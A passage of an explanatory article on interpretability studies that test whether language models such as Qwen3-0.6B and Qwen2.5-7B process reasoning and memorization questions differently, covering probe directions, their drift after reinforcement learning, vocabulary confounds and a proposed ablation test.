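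According to *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Hong and colleagues (a different group from the Epoch AI team) reported in 2025 that a single direction can separate questions that rely on reasoning from those that rely on memorization. Other researchers have since used such a direction to guide a model's training, assuming it stays the same throughout.

*Beyond Fixed Directions*, by Nabi, tests that assumption on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The study used 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions, chosen to be roughly similar in length. In the best layer, a single direction classified 99.75% of the questions correctly, matching the accuracy of a classifier that used all 1,024 numbers.

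Nabi then repeated the analysis on the model after reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems. A single direction still separated the two groups perfectly, but that direction had changed. The average cosine between the old and new directions was 0.45, where 1 means they are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. Anyone who kept using the old direction after training would therefore be relying on an outdated measurement.

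The separation alone is weak evidence of two processes. A classifier given only the words in each question got 96% right. Mathematics problems and trivia questions use different vocabulary, so the model's activity could differ because of the topic alone. The direction might show only that the model has identified a mathematics problem, which it would do whether it then solved the problem or recalled the answer.

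In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored 16 models on 24 benchmarks. They classified each benchmark by whether most of its questions mainly require retrieving information or transforming it, for example by calculating or comparing. They treated the two as ends of a continuum because most tasks involve some of both.

The researchers examined the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B just before it answered, for all 24 benchmarks. One measure was attention entropy, which describes how widely a layer spreads its attention over the words of the prompt. It is 0 if all the attention goes to one word, and about 1.39 if four words receive equal shares. Another was the share of numbers in a layer's output that are close to zero.

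They also studied the Qwen model, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on two knowledge benchmarks and two reasoning benchmarks. They trained a simple classifier on each layer to see how early in the model a classifier could pick out the correct option. The two kinds of benchmark originally had different prompts, which alone could have produced a difference, so the researchers ran every benchmark with both prompts.

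Wang and colleagues report systematic differences between the two kinds of task, but make no claim about cause. The benchmarks also differ in subject and wording, as Nabi's questions did, which could affect the same measures. In both studies, the models examined internally had about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and leading commercial models may work differently.

A more revealing experiment would use questions that are nearly identical but that a model is likely to answer in different ways, such as the earlier example of the sum from 1 to 100, which a model may recall, and the sum from 1 to 137. A classifier based on vocabulary could hardly distinguish the two, because their wording is almost the same. Researchers could then suppress part of the model's activity while it answers. If this stopped the model from giving the first sum but not the second, and suppressing a different part did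 the reverse, they would have direct evidence that the model uses separate processes.
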